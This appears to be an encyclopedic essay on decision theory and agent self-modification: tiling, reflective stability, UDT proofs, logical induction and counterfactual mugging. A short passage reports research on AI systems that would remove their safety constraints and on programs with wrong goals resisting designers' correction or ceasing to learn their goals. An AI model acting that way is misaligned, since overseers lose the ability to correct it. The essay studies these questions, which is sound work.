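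The agent wants the same things at both times, but its edit at time 1 affects two players and its edit at time 3 affects only one. An agent that foresees this shift has a reason to prevent it. At any time t, a CDT agent would therefore want to rewrite itself to always choose the action that would have been best given what it could cause at t. The rewritten agent takes one box if the predictor studies it after t, and both boxes if the predictor studied it earlier.

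EDT agents have similar reasons to rewrite themselves. In XOR blackmail, an unedited EDT agent would pay if it received the message. Before any message arrives, however, the agent can see that a policy of refusing costs less on average, so it would edit itself to refuse.

### An old copy of the code

Soares and Fallenstein built a case called Retro Blackmail to show that when a CDT agent rewrites itself, its successor keeps an important weakness. The choice of decision theory therefore matters even for a program that can edit itself.

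A researcher has a copy of a wealthy trading program's original code and can use it to predict the program perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the program $150 million each unless the program pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. After the researcher gets the code but before they decide whether to release the virus, the program can edit itself so that it will never pay. The researcher's prediction takes this possibility into account.

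A program that would make the edit is safe, because the researcher foresees the edit and leaves the program alone. But a CDT agent knows that the prediction comes from a separate copy of its code, which its own edit cannot change. If the researcher expects the agent to pay, he will release the virus whether or not the agent edits itself, and an agent that has made itself unable to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the researcher expects it to refuse, the edit makes no difference. So the agent concludes that the edit can only hurt it. If it is certain that the researcher's copy would turn down the edit, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid being edited.

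The successor reasons the same way, because the researcher's copy was already beyond its causal influence when the successor was created. Choosing a whole policy in advance doesn't help if the agent still considers only physical effects, so an updateless CDT agent also defects against its twin.

An agent that treats its decision about the edit as the output of a procedure that the researcher's copy also runs comes to the opposite conclusion and makes the edit. If it makes the edit, the copy would too, so the researcher will expect a refusal and there will be no virus. If it declines, it loses $100 million. FDT and UDT agents can reason this way, but they don't strictly need the edit, because they would refuse to pay even without it.

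### The causal theorist's answer

Some causal theorists accept that CDT gives different advice at different times. Yudkowsky and Soares name the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce among them.

This position is less strange than the word "inconsistent" suggests. A doctor may recommend a vaccine before a patient catches a disease and advise against it afterwards, when it can no longer prevent the disease. Likewise, an edit can improve only the scans that come after it. The causal theorist can add that people sometimes have good reason to give up a correct way of reasoning. If an eccentric offered a fortune to anyone who took a pill that made them bad at arithmetic, many sensible people would take it, even though arithmetic would still be correct.

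Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent would sometimes have reason to rewrite itself. They imagine a mind reader who gives a million dollars only to agents that she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or only to agents that follow EDT. An FDT agent that could rewrite itself before meeting her would have reason to become the kind of agent she rewards. No decision theory can be the best one to have in every possible environment, so a claim that a theory endorses itself has to be limited to certain environments.

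Retro Blackmail therefore adds little against someone who already thinks it rational to take both boxes. They will say that the edit would have been useless to the CDT agent, and that the agent was unlucky that the researcher expected its copy to pay. But the case shows that a CDT agent can't match an FDT agent's results merely by editing itself, however early it starts.

### Reflective stability and tiling

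A decision theory is reflectively stable if it does not advise its user to replace it. Some philosophers call such a theory self-recommending.

Tiling is a broader idea that can apply to an agent's goals, its beliefs or a safety rule as well as its decision theory. A property tiles if the agent's earlier stages don't want to change it in later stages, so that it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to change what that later self does, given the opportunity. This trust is relative to some range of possible changes. For example, an agent might reject every edit to its goals but welcome a change that made it faster.

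Demski's interest in the subject comes from AI safety. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for research partners, argues that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are effectively in a fight with it and must make sure it never gets the chance. Demski also uses tiling to test theories of rationality, and thinks it rules out most existing decision theories.

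Failing this test is probably more informative than passing it. A program that rejects every edit, including one that would fix an obvious bug, passes the test but may still make terrible decisions.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a stability result that uses neither FDT nor UDT. Their example is a chess program that gets a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

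- If it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, it makes the change, because nothing can score higher than a constant 1.
- If it uses its present utility function but ignores how an edit would alter its later moves, it is indifferent to edits and may ruin itself by accident.
- If it foresees how the edited program would play, and scores those games by its present utility function, it leaves the function alone, because a program that always gets 1 has no reason to win.

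Everitt and colleagues show that a program of the last kind makes only harmless edits to itself. Its later versions still choose optimally by the original utility function in every situation it actually reaches, even if it breaks ties between equally good edits at random.

Their proof assumes that what the program observes depends on its actions in the world and not on its edits to itself, which rules out a predictor who reads its code. Under this assumption, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that foresees the effects of its edits has no reason to change how it chooses. A CDT agent can have such a reason when others respond to how it would choose.

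This stability can also be unwelcome. Everitt and colleagues point out that a program given the wrong goals will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. A program meant to learn its goals gradually may prefer to stop learning and keep the ones it has.

### Whether FDT endorses itself

Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT endorses its own use in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. They base this on having tried and failed to construct a fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory, and they offer no proof.

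The paper's formula has problems in asymmetric games. Suppose someone copies an agent, and a coin flip then decides which copy is the guard and which is the prisoner. Each copy learns its role and presses a red or green button. The payoffs are the same as when one agent pressed two buttons in turn: $10 each for two greens, $5 each for two reds and nothing for a mismatch.

The guard and the prisoner observe different things, so F(guard) and F(prisoner) are separate variables, and a function need not give the same output on different inputs. When the guard imagines F(guard) as "green", it leaves F(prisoner) unchanged. This holds even if both outputs depend on some earlier step in the agent's reasoning, because the "do" in the formula sets F(guard) directly and cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. The result is the flaw Dai found in UDT 1.0. A guard that is confident enough that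 the prisoner will press red presses red too, the prisoner reasons the same way, and each gets $5.

If the agent foresaw this before the copying, it would pay almost $5 for an edit that made it press green in either role. So an agent that follows the formula as written does not always want to keep following it.

The same objection is less clear in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Under the earlier payoffs, defecting adds $1,000 to one's own payoff and costs the other player $1,000,000. A guard that takes its role as given and treats the prisoner's choice as independent defects. But an FDT agent isn't supposed to condition on what it has observed. If it counts itself as equally likely to have been either copy, setting F(guard) to "cooperate" costs it $1,000 in the half of cases where it is the guard and gains it $1,000,000 in the half where it is the prisoner. Cooperating is worth $499,500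 more on average, so the agent cooperates even if the two outputs aren't linked. Averaging over the two roles doesn't help in the button game, because both players always get the same amount.

The remedy for the button game is again to choose a policy for both roles at once. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this version of FDT, so the objection applies only to the formula they used for simplicity. But their claim that FDT endorses itself then depends on the policy-choosing version, and there is a proof for that kind of agent.

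### The proof for UDT 1.1

UDT's main attraction was that agents using it would not need to bind themselves. As far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published a theorem showing this, so they set out to prove one.

In one formal model, an agent's policy is a list of pairs, each containing an observation and the act the agent would perform on observing it. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they force particular pairs into the list. Every self-modifying act has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot could alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, or it could only pretend to solder.

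A policy's effective policy is one that produces the same outward behaviour without any edits. Suppose the hitchhiker's policy is to edit itself in the desert so that it will pay, and to keep the money in the city. Because of the edit, it will pay in the city. Its effective policy is to pretend to edit itself in the desert and then pay in the city. If a policy contains several edits, one replaces them one at a time until none remain.

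The theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. The agent's expected utility therefore can't depend on whether it pays because it edited itself or because paying was already its policy.

The proof is then short. Take any policy π that contains edits, and call its effective policy eff(π). Since eff(π) contains no edits, it is its own effective policy. So π and eff(π) share an effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

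EU(π) = EU(eff(π))

A UDT 1.1 agent compares all policies, so for any policy π that edits the agent's later reasoning, it also considers eff(π), which makes no edits and does at least as well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

A CDT agent in the desert cannot choose eff(π), because its choice there does not determine what it will do in the city. Editing its later reasoning gives it a kind of control that a UDT 1.1 agent already has.

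The theorem needs an assumption like Policy Fairness, because a driver who gave rides only to agents with edited code would give any agent a reason to edit itself. But by assuming that only outward behaviour matters, Policy Fairness also excludes less contrived cases, in which the time and energy an agent spends on thinking affect how well it does. For example, an agent that had to compare 2 to the power of 1,024 policies before opening an umbrella would have a strong reason to switch to a faster procedure, and the theorem does not apply to it.

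The framework also covers only edits that are certain to work and do not depend on the agent's current policy. It excludes problems in which edits can undo one another in an endless loop. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

### Trusting a choice one cannot foresee

More fundamentally, they are also dissatisfied with this theorem because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses everything in one calculation, so no earlier stage has to rely on the judgment of a later one. Repeating the calculation later only gives the same answer.

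An agent can have reason to trust choices it can't predict. Someone who hires a stronger chess player to play for them can't list the player's moves in advance, but may have good reason to expect a win. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this kind of trust a requirement in their 2013 work on tiling, and called it the Vingean principle. A good tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict its later self's choices but trusts them because of what it knows about how its later self chooses.

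Researchers first studied tiling in agents that act only on what they can prove, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to such agents trusting their own later proofs. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities, but agents that reason this way still had trouble representing themselves. MIRI researchers solved that problem with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that can report the output of any computation, including one that consults the oracle. But an agent with such a device can look up what its later self will do, so it doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

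Demski and colleagues therefore turned to UDT 1.0, in which an agent works out each choice separately and may be unsure how it will make the others. Such an agent sometimes has good reason to rewrite itself, as in the button game, so a theorem has to exclude these cases somehow.

The paper's simplest version excludes cases like the button game. It assumes that if some whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each act in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own act when the agent considers it separately. This assumption fails in the button game, where pressing green in both roles is the better policy but each green press looks worse by itself. Where the assumption holds, the agent never strictly prefers an edit. The paper acknowledges that this explains little, since the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions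 are good.

### Five assumptions

Their main theorem replaces that assumption with five others, so that the agent has to reason about its own way of choosing. Suppose an agent chooses once on Monday and again on Friday, and one of its options on Monday is an edit that determines what it will do on Friday.

Limited Self-Modification is the assumption that an edit fixes exactly one other choice. The edit cannot force the agent to make further edits, and it cannot change the agent's choice to make that edit.

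Fine-Grained Fairness is related to Policy Fairness but more detailed. It requires that making the edit on Monday be worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then doing on Friday what the edit would have forced.

Knowledge of Decision Procedure means that the agent is certain it will follow UDT 1.0 on Friday. It does not have to know which act UDT 1.0 will choose.

Under Action Coordination, the agent is certain that whichever choice looks best on Friday when considered alone is also part of the best pair of choices for Monday and Friday. This rules out the button game, where red can look best alone even though the best pair is green both times.

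The "argmax" of a set of options is the one with the highest value. Faith in Joint Argmax applies when the agent can already put a value on the best pair of choices. It requires the agent to expect at least that value if it knows that Friday's choice will be the act that belongs to the best pair, but not which act that is.

With these assumptions, the agent can compare the edit with its other options on Monday. Each line below is worth at least as much as the one before it:

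1. Make the edit on Monday.
2. Pretend to make the edit, and do on Friday what it would have forced. (Fine-Grained Fairness makes this equal to the first line.)
3. Take the best pair of choices for the two days, with no edit on Monday.
4. Make the best choice on Monday that isn't an edit, given that Friday's choice will be "whichever act belongs to the best pair". (This step uses Faith in Joint Argmax.)
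5. Make the best such choice on Monday, given that Friday's choice will be "whichever act looks best on Friday". (Action Coordination makes this equal to the line before.)
6. Make the best such choice on Monday. (Knowledge of Decision Procedure makes this equal too, because the agent already knew that it would choose that way on Friday.)

So the edit is worth no more than the best choice on Monday that leaves Friday's choice open. The proof satisfies the Vingean principle because the agent never needs to know what it will do on Friday.

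The theorem implies that a UDT 1.0 agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, though it might still make an edit that it considers exactly as good as its other options. Because the agent compares all its options using its own prior, an agent with an unreasonable prior can satisfy the theorem and still choose badly.

An earlier proof used a cruder form of Action Coordination, which assumed that learning one of an agent's choices never changes which other choice is best. That would exclude most ordinary planning, since the best thing to pack on Friday usually depends on the ticket bought on Monday. The newer assumption requires agreement only at the best pair of choices.

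### What the authors doubt

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. They compare it to a chess player knowing how good their next move will be before knowing which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

An agent that doubts its later reasoning may prefer to override it, even when the override wouldn't change its choice. Suppose an agent will choose among several doors on Friday. On Monday it rates door 7 at $10 and every other door lower. It is certain that on Friday it will open whichever door its own estimates rate highest, but it hasn't worked through all of those estimates, and it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the highest-rated door will be worthless. It therefore values Friday's choice at $9, and an edit that forces it to open door 7 at $10. It prefers the edit by $1, even though it would have opened door 7 anyway.

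This is a natural state for a limited reasoner. People often commit themselves in advance because they don't trust themselves to think clearly later, even when they would have thought clearly. The theorem assumes that the agent has no such doubt, though one might hope that a theory of self-trust would explain when the doubt is reasonable.

The restriction to edits that fix a single choice is also severe, as the paper acknowledges. Replacing CDT with FDT changes what an agent would do in countless situations, so the theorem doesn't cover the kind of rewrite that this subject began with. According to the paper, others can probably relax the restriction a good deal, but not entirely. An agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of an edit that changes it permanently, so it can't learn whether such edits are good.

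Another weakness is that the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities, because it has to estimate the value of acting on its later estimates. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out. Demski and colleagues think a realistic theorem must deal with computational uncertainty directly, but they offer only conjectures about how.

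### Later results

Demski has since written a second paper on tiling, "Communication & Trust". *Understanding Trust Project Update*, a note from January 2026, describes it as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treated self-modifying acts as a separate class whose effects were certain. In the newer paper, any act might disrupt the agent's later computation, and the agent estimates the probability of this. This is closer to real life, where ordinary activity can damage a physical machine or a person.

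An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, addresses the assumption that the original authors liked least. If an agent undervalues its own later choice by at most some amount, and the other assumptions hold exactly, it prefers an edit by at most that amount. In the doors example, the amount is $1. The manuscript also covers an agent that faces the same choices many times and learns from the results. Under further conditions, its average error and its average preference for edits both shrink towards zero.

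Those further conditions exclude some important cases. One route requires the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent, which leaves out agents whose choices are evidence about one another, such as a gym-goer whose decision this week is a good predictor of next week's. Another route doesn't require independence, but the agent must commit to trying every combination of choices repeatedly, at an ever-decreasing rate, which an agent that chooses only once can't do. The proof also assumes that each combination has a constant average payoff. This may not hold if a predictor rewards reliable habits, because an occasional experiment may then be rewarded differently. Both routes keep the limit of one choice per edit.

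Sam Eisenstat also has a limited tiling result for agents that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, according to *Seeking Collaborators*.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) concerns a different limit, which affects agents that accept an edit only after verifying that it is an improvement. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The paper gives related results about the relation between an agent and a proposed edit. Restricting the agent to a finite set of proposals and bounded tests would remove the difficulty, but a better measure of performance would not. This doesn't contradict the tiling theorems, because their agents compare expected utilities instead of verifying edits, and the theorems assume that the agents can make this comparison.

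The UDT theorems remain unfinished. Their most active researcher, Demski, now spends less effort on perfecting decision theory and more on modelling trust between agents that do update on evidence, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Demski models two reasoners, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing progress in AI, and asks when the first should trust the second.

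### Whether one agent's choices must agree

The theorems bear on rationality only if wanting to rewrite oneself is a defect, and causal decision theorists deny that it is. One argument that it is a defect starts from what makes separate choices belong to a single agent. The parts of an animal mostly serve common purposes. Its eyes find food, its legs reach the food, and its stomach supplies energy to both. If an agent's choices on Monday and Friday belong together in a similar way, a good decision theory shouldn't set them against each other. Yet a hitchhiker stranded in the desert who follows CDT would pay to stop its later self from doing what that self will think best.

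By one definition, an agent's selves are in needless conflict if a different way of choosing would leave some of them better off by their own standards and none worse off. Two copies that both defect in a prisoner's dilemma meet this definition, because each would do better if both cooperated. The hitchhiker's selves do not, because the self in the city judges that paying would cost $1,000 and gain nothing, so a change that helps the self in the desert makes the self in the city worse off.

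Finding fault with the hitchhiker as well requires assuming that its selves share a wish for money and survival and also weigh one another's situations by a common prior, as an updateless agent's selves do. The common prior is a substantial extra requirement, since CDT and EDT agents need only their present beliefs to choose.

An agent could reject the demand. When Omega asks for $10 after the coin lands heads, the agent may answer that it wants money in the actual world and has no use for $100 in a world where the coin landed tails. Its possible selves then want different things, as two people might, so refusing to pay doesn't put the agent in conflict with itself.

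This agent runs into difficulty before the coin flip, when it would normally count both outcomes and gladly sign an agreement to pay. Signing would once again bind a later self that will disagree. To avoid that, the agent would have to stop accepting a loss in one possible future in exchange for a larger gain in another, which would also remove its reason to insure its house against fire.

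## When later thinking is better than earlier thinking

An updateless agent's selves avoid conflict by deferring to the same prior. In the examples so far, that prior was good. It assigned even odds to fair coins and included whatever arithmetic the agent needed, so the agent lost little by deferring to it.

Real agents form their earliest beliefs before working out what those beliefs imply. Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. A logically omniscient agent, one that knew every consequence of its beliefs, would not have this computational uncertainty. Any other agent that acts on its prior is relying on opinions it formed when it had thought less.

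### A digit of pi

Counterlogical mugging replaces Omega's coin with a digit of pi. In binary, every digit is 0 or 1, and Omega picks one so far along that the agent has no idea which it is. If the digit is 1, Omega asks for $100. If it is 0, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on being told that it was 1. The digit turns out to be 1. By a prior with even odds, the two policies are worth:

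Pay: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse: $0

The calculation is the same as for a coin, but the coin could have landed the other way. The digit could never have been 0, so the agent gives up $100 for the sake of an impossible case. A logically omniscient agent, whose prior already contains every digit of pi, would refuse to pay. Whether UDT recommends paying therefore depends on how much arithmetic the agent had done when it formed its prior.

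In a discussion with readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Abram Demski remarked that paying seems less compelling the closer the digit is to the start of pi. In binary, pi begins 11.001, and few people would pay $100 because its first digit might have been 0. But a prior from before the agent learned any arithmetic could also give even odds on that digit.

### The same coin every week

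Demski also considers a repeated version of the ordinary mugging in which every round uses the same coin flip. The coin landed heads, and Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100. If it had landed tails, Omega would have simulated the agent being told that the coin landed heads, and given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent paid.

Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, so a UDT agent that pays once pays every week. (This assumes it can afford to and discounts later weeks enough to keep the total finite.) After a hundred weeks, it has given away $10,000.

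If Omega flips a new coin each week, an agent that pays can expect to come out ahead over the years. But if Omega flips only once and uses that result every week, an agent that saw heads in the first week keeps paying and never gets anything back. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent may still be paying after checking the digit many times.

Some readers weren't troubled by the example. One pointed out that it resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Someone who would risk $10,000 for an even chance of $1,000,000 has no obvious reason to object to paying in instalments. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition, and came to prefer a different example.

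### Lizard World

Suppose the agent's prior gives a 99% chance of being on Earth and a 1% chance of being in Lizard World, where the lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake. They pay $1,000,000 to any visitor whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere else, including on Earth. A policy of paying Omega on Earth is then worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, while a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000.

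A UDT agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega. It will still refuse after a lifetime of evidence that it lives on Earth, because that evidence doesn't change the prior.

One could stipulate a prior that gives such beings almost no weight, but an agent that has to learn what sort of world it is in needs a broad prior. The standard example, Solomonoff's prior, gives some weight to every universe a computer program could generate, including many that contain such beings, and more weight to simpler universes.

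One reader objected that an ordinary Bayesian can have the same trouble, such as by believing in a silent god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that an updateful agent can at least revise such beliefs as evidence comes in, and a teacher can correct its expectations, whereas for a UDT agent only the original weight counts. Another reader suggested that lizards who reward a given act and lizards who punish it would cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but still expects distant possibilities to sway the agent in many situations unless someone designs the prior to prevent it. The cancellation would have to be nearly exact, since a small imbalance multiplied by a large reward can exceed $4,950.

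### Logical induction

Repairing UDT requires an account of how beliefs improve with thought. The most developed one is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Demski and colleagues introduce it through the Dutch book argument, a traditional argument for the laws of probability. If someone's probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that they will accept but that is certain to lose them money.

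For the test to be fair, the bookmaker must know no more than the bettor. This condition is hard to define in mathematics, because a bookmaker who starts from the same axioms but calculates further can always win. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent's beliefs be hard to exploit. The agent's probabilities act like prices in a market for mathematical claims, and the agent adjusts them as it thinks. No trader with a feasible method of calculation should be able to make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited sum.

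A logical inductor can revise any of its probabilities for mathematical statements, and in the long run they become very good. One difficulty with using them as the prior in UDT is that the guarantees barely constrain the early probabilities, so a policy based on those is arbitrary. But if the agent waits for better ones, it will have worked out the digit of pi and will refuse to pay.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar failure. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows a bit b, either 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it would take the $5 if b were 0. With a reward of $100, an agent that takes the $5 whenever b is 0 averages ½ × $5 + ½ × $110 = $57.50, and one that always takes the $10 gets $10. But an agent that uses a logical inductor already knows b when it chooses,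 so when b is 0 it compares only the $5 and the $10, and takes the $10.

Another problem is that a UDT policy specifies an act for each observation, but thinking changes an agent's beliefs without any new observation. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation. At any moment, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating all those probabilities would be far longer than any sentence it has a probability for. The agent therefore can't average over its possible states of belief as UDT requires.

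Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction solves the problem of size by extending the agent's beliefs to these oversized sentences, so that each revision can count as ordinary Bayesian learning from an observation. The agent must still judge what would follow from acting a certain way in a given state of belief, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture what would make those judgments sensible. They describe an earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to build UDT on logical induction as "not a very good one".

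A rougher method, from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, runs a logical inductor briefly and uses it to choose a policy for using the conclusions of one that runs longer. The brief run ends before the inductor has worked out the digit of pi, so it can still choose to pay, and the agent can later revise everything except the policy. But the result depends on the length of the first run. If it is too short, the inductor's probabilities are noise, and if it is too long, the inductor has already worked out the digit. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* instead relies on proofs about what the agent would have earned with another strategy, so it presupposes the account of counterpossibles that FDT lacks.

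Other work defends deciding later. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, points out that early plans are too rigid to allow for the unexpected. Under certain assumptions, logical inductors come to believe they will do better by thinking longer before choosing. Diffractor admits that those assumptions contain "all the interesting philosophy". The assumptions must at least exclude counterlogical mugging, where an agent that works out the digit before choosing does worse on average.

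### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent's prior may also leave out a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). One driver, Alice, gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly and then moves first.

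Alice does best with a policy of always daring, because the other driver foresees it and swerves. Now suppose that, with probability p, the other driver is crazy and will dare whatever she does. Always daring is worth −10p. A policy of swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1, because both kinds of driver will dare against it. Alice should always dare if p is below 1/10.

The difficulty comes when Alice has never thought of crazy drivers. She settles on always daring, sees the other driver dare, and only then realizes that the driver might be crazy. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given to crazy drivers at the start, and switches to the policy that would then have been best. If Alice decides that this probability should have been one half, she values always daring at −5, so she swerves.

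If she decides that the probability should have been 5%, always daring was worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she drives on even though she can see that the other car won't swerve. An open-minded agent may revise which possibilities it considers and how much weight they should have had from the start, but it doesn't then condition on its observations.

An open-minded agent gives up a fixed plan and some protection from manipulation. If a normal driver foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can dare to make her think of them. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that returns to its old plan whenever open-mindedness would let someone exploit it in this way. In this game, that version always dares, so it gets −5 on average if half of drivers are crazy. They show that an agent cannot always be both unexploitable and optimal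 by its revised prior, and they prefer the exploitable version. An agent of that kind might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for example because others can predict a fixed plan more easily.

Open-mindedness doesn't help with the digit of pi. The agent already knew that the digit might be 0 or 1, so calculating it brings no new possibility to mind, and the agent keeps paying. Macé and colleagues leave computational uncertainty to later work.

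### Letting old facts into the prior

Demski considers a broader repair, in which the agent eventually accepts everything it learns. Let P₀ be the original prior and Pₙ an ordinary Bayesian's beliefs after n steps of evidence. Under a condition called Eventual Learning, the agent at time t follows UDT with P_{f(t)} as its prior, where f(t) grows without limit but can lag behind t.

Suppose the lag is a year. If Omega flips a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because the latest flip is not yet in its prior. If Omega keeps using the same flip, the agent pays for a year, losing about $5,200, and then stops. It also eventually accepts that it lives on Earth and stops trying to please the lizards.

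An agent that stops paying loses dynamic consistency. Before the coin flip, it would have wanted to pay forever, because each payment was worth $4,950 under its prior at the time. So it would have signed a contract to stop its later self from quitting, and UDT was supposed to make such contracts unnecessary.

In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic raises this objection, saying that UDT agents depart from updateful behaviour only when they have a good reason. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is only as good as the prior. In a textbook problem, the author stipulates a good prior, but nobody does this for an agent in the real world, and the tiling theorems don't supply one either.

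To show why an agent might doubt its prior, Demski imagines people designing an AI system that will use UDT. They want it to use humanity's prior but have narrowed this down to two candidates, and acting on an average of the two would be catastrophic according to the correct one. They would surely want the system to find out which candidate is correct and act on that one. People are in much the same position themselves, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

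This is a good argument for some revision, but it doesn't show how fast to revise or which facts the revision should use. Demski does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. One could instead keep plain UDT and look for a prior that limits how much distant possibilities can reward the agent. It is an open question whether such a prior could still be broad enough to learn from. The agent would also be deceiving itself unless the world has such limits.

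### Geometric UDT

A later proposal, Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025), treats the choice of policy as a negotiation between hypotheses. Demski imagines an AI system that gives even odds to people valuing puppies or rainbows and will find out which within seconds of being switched on. It can fill the world with either. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

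If each hypothesis concerns only the world in which it is true, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that. It is worth 95 on average, so even an updateless agent acts on what it learns. But people might also care about what happens in worlds other than their own, as someone does who cares about events in a simulation or in a purely mathematical structure. If they care about both worlds equally, the values are:

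| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Whichever people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT agent now makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies.

Geometric UDT begins with a fallback policy, π₀, which is whatever an updateful agent would do. Here that means making whichever thing people value. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of every hypothesis's gain over the fallback:

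Π (EU(π | H) − EU(π₀ | H))

where the product runs over the hypotheses H. Every gain must be at least zero, since otherwise two losses could multiply to a positive number. Always making rainbows would cost the puppy hypothesis 90, so the agent can't do that. In this example no policy benefits both hypotheses, and the fallback stands. If puppies were cheaper to make in the rainbow world and rainbows cheaper in the puppy world, the two hypotheses could trade.

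The agent can act on what it learns because no hypothesis does worse than it would under an updateful agent. But the agent gives up optimality by its own prior, under which the chosen policy scores 95 and rainbows everywhere scores 100. An agent that judged its own design by that prior would rewrite itself to follow plain UDT. Demski notes that the bargain still maximizes expected utility under some other prior, a "fair" one rather than the agent's honest one.

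A reader objected that if people would care equally about both worlds, making rainbows everywhere is correct because rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be true if the even odds described people's preferences, but that if they describe ignorance of those preferences, a world of rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe for people who value puppies.

The method has trouble when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Any policy that is an improvement under one is a loss under the other, which rules it out. Every remaining policy has zero gain under both, so the product of all the gains is zero, and the agent has no reason to choose policies that would be improvements under the other hypotheses.

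Its advice in counterfactual mugging depends on how one divides the prior. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying does worse than the fallback under the heads hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes, paying is a gain, so the agent pays.

In the 2024 essay, Demski gave a simpler calculation for repeated mugging on one coin. The agent starts with $500, Omega will ask for $100 five times, and the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth on heads and on tails. Paying twice gives $300 × $20,500, or 6,150,000, slightly more than the 6,100,000 from paying three times, so the agent pays twice, whereas plain UDT would pay all five times. This matches the feeling that a few payments are reasonable and endless ones are not. But the result depends on measuring gains from a fallback of $0. If gains were measured from the $500 that a refuser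 keeps, the agent could only lose on heads and would never agree to pay.

### Soto's trade-off

Each repair lets the agent learn more but makes it easier to exploit or less consistent. Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that no theory can avoid this kind of trade-off. An agent that lets a later act depend on a piece of information can respond well to it, but others may exploit that dependence. If Alice swerves whenever the other driver dares, she never crashes, but anyone who can predict her can make her swerve by daring.

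Alice's best policy depends on whether she thinks more than one driver in ten is crazy. Soto claims that this holds generally, and that no rule for when to respond to information works for every agent regardless of its beliefs. An agent can't solve this problem by waiting to learn more. If it uses what it learns to decide how responsive to be, others can exploit that decision too, and if it doesn't, it is following a fixed policy.

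As a compromise, one reader suggested updating on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has to act as though it didn't know a digit of pi, and it still pays when Omega flips a coin. The reader accepted that it would lose money in counterlogical muggings, which are probably uncommon. Soto doubts that calculation and observation are sharply distinct, since reading a calculator's display seems to be both. More seriously, an agent that updates on its calculations will give way once it works out that someone else won't, so it does well only if others don't exploit this.

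### What Dai thinks UDT leaves open

Wei Dai has also become less confident in the theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai is unsure whether UDT is even on the right track, and suggests that its supporters should have presented it as evidence of how many problems remain. Two of the problems on Dai's list are how to define logical counterfactuals and how to be updateless about logic. The others are less familiar:

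- Some values refer to oneself, such as wanting money for this copy of an agent and not for its twin. An agent with such values would want to change them before being copied. UDT assumes that agents don't have them, but people seem to.
- Philosophers disagree about how to reason when one might be any of several observers. UDT treats their rival answers as different preferences, without explaining where those preferences come from.
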